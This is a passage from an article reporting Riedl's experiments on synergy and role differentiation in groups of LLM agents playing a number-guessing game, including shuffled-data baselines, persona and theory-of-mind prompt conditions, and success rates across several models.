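Much therefore depends on the comparison with shuffled data. In one version, Riedl swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but destroys any stable roles. If synergy disappears after this swap, it depends on which agent does what. In another version, he rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts the way agents adapt to each other over time. He also removes gradual trends from the data and, as a stricter check, compares the agents with simple programs that search for the number without coordinating.

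The main experiment had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and a suggested search strategy. In the second, they also received a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

The pairwise test found significant synergy in 37% of the groups with only the rules, 44% of those with personas and 18% of those with the extra instruction. But the extra instruction was the only condition in which three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error better than shuffled data did. Agents in that condition also differed most consistently from one another. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned a collection of individuals into a group with distinct roles and a common goal. However, the instruction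 told agents to "complement the group", so they may just have been following it.

The synergy results also depend on the correction used. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed linear trends, only the groups with the extra instruction lacked significant synergy (p = 0.99). When he used the simple search programs as the baseline instead, only those groups showed significant synergy (p = 0.025).

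The extra instruction to think about the other agents did not clearly help groups solve the task either, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a team needs both a shared goal and different roles. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, and in three of them, groups with only personas succeeded more often than groups that also had the instruction. With Qwen3, the success rate was 71% with personas alone and 58% with the instruction added. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck trying to work out what the others would do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.
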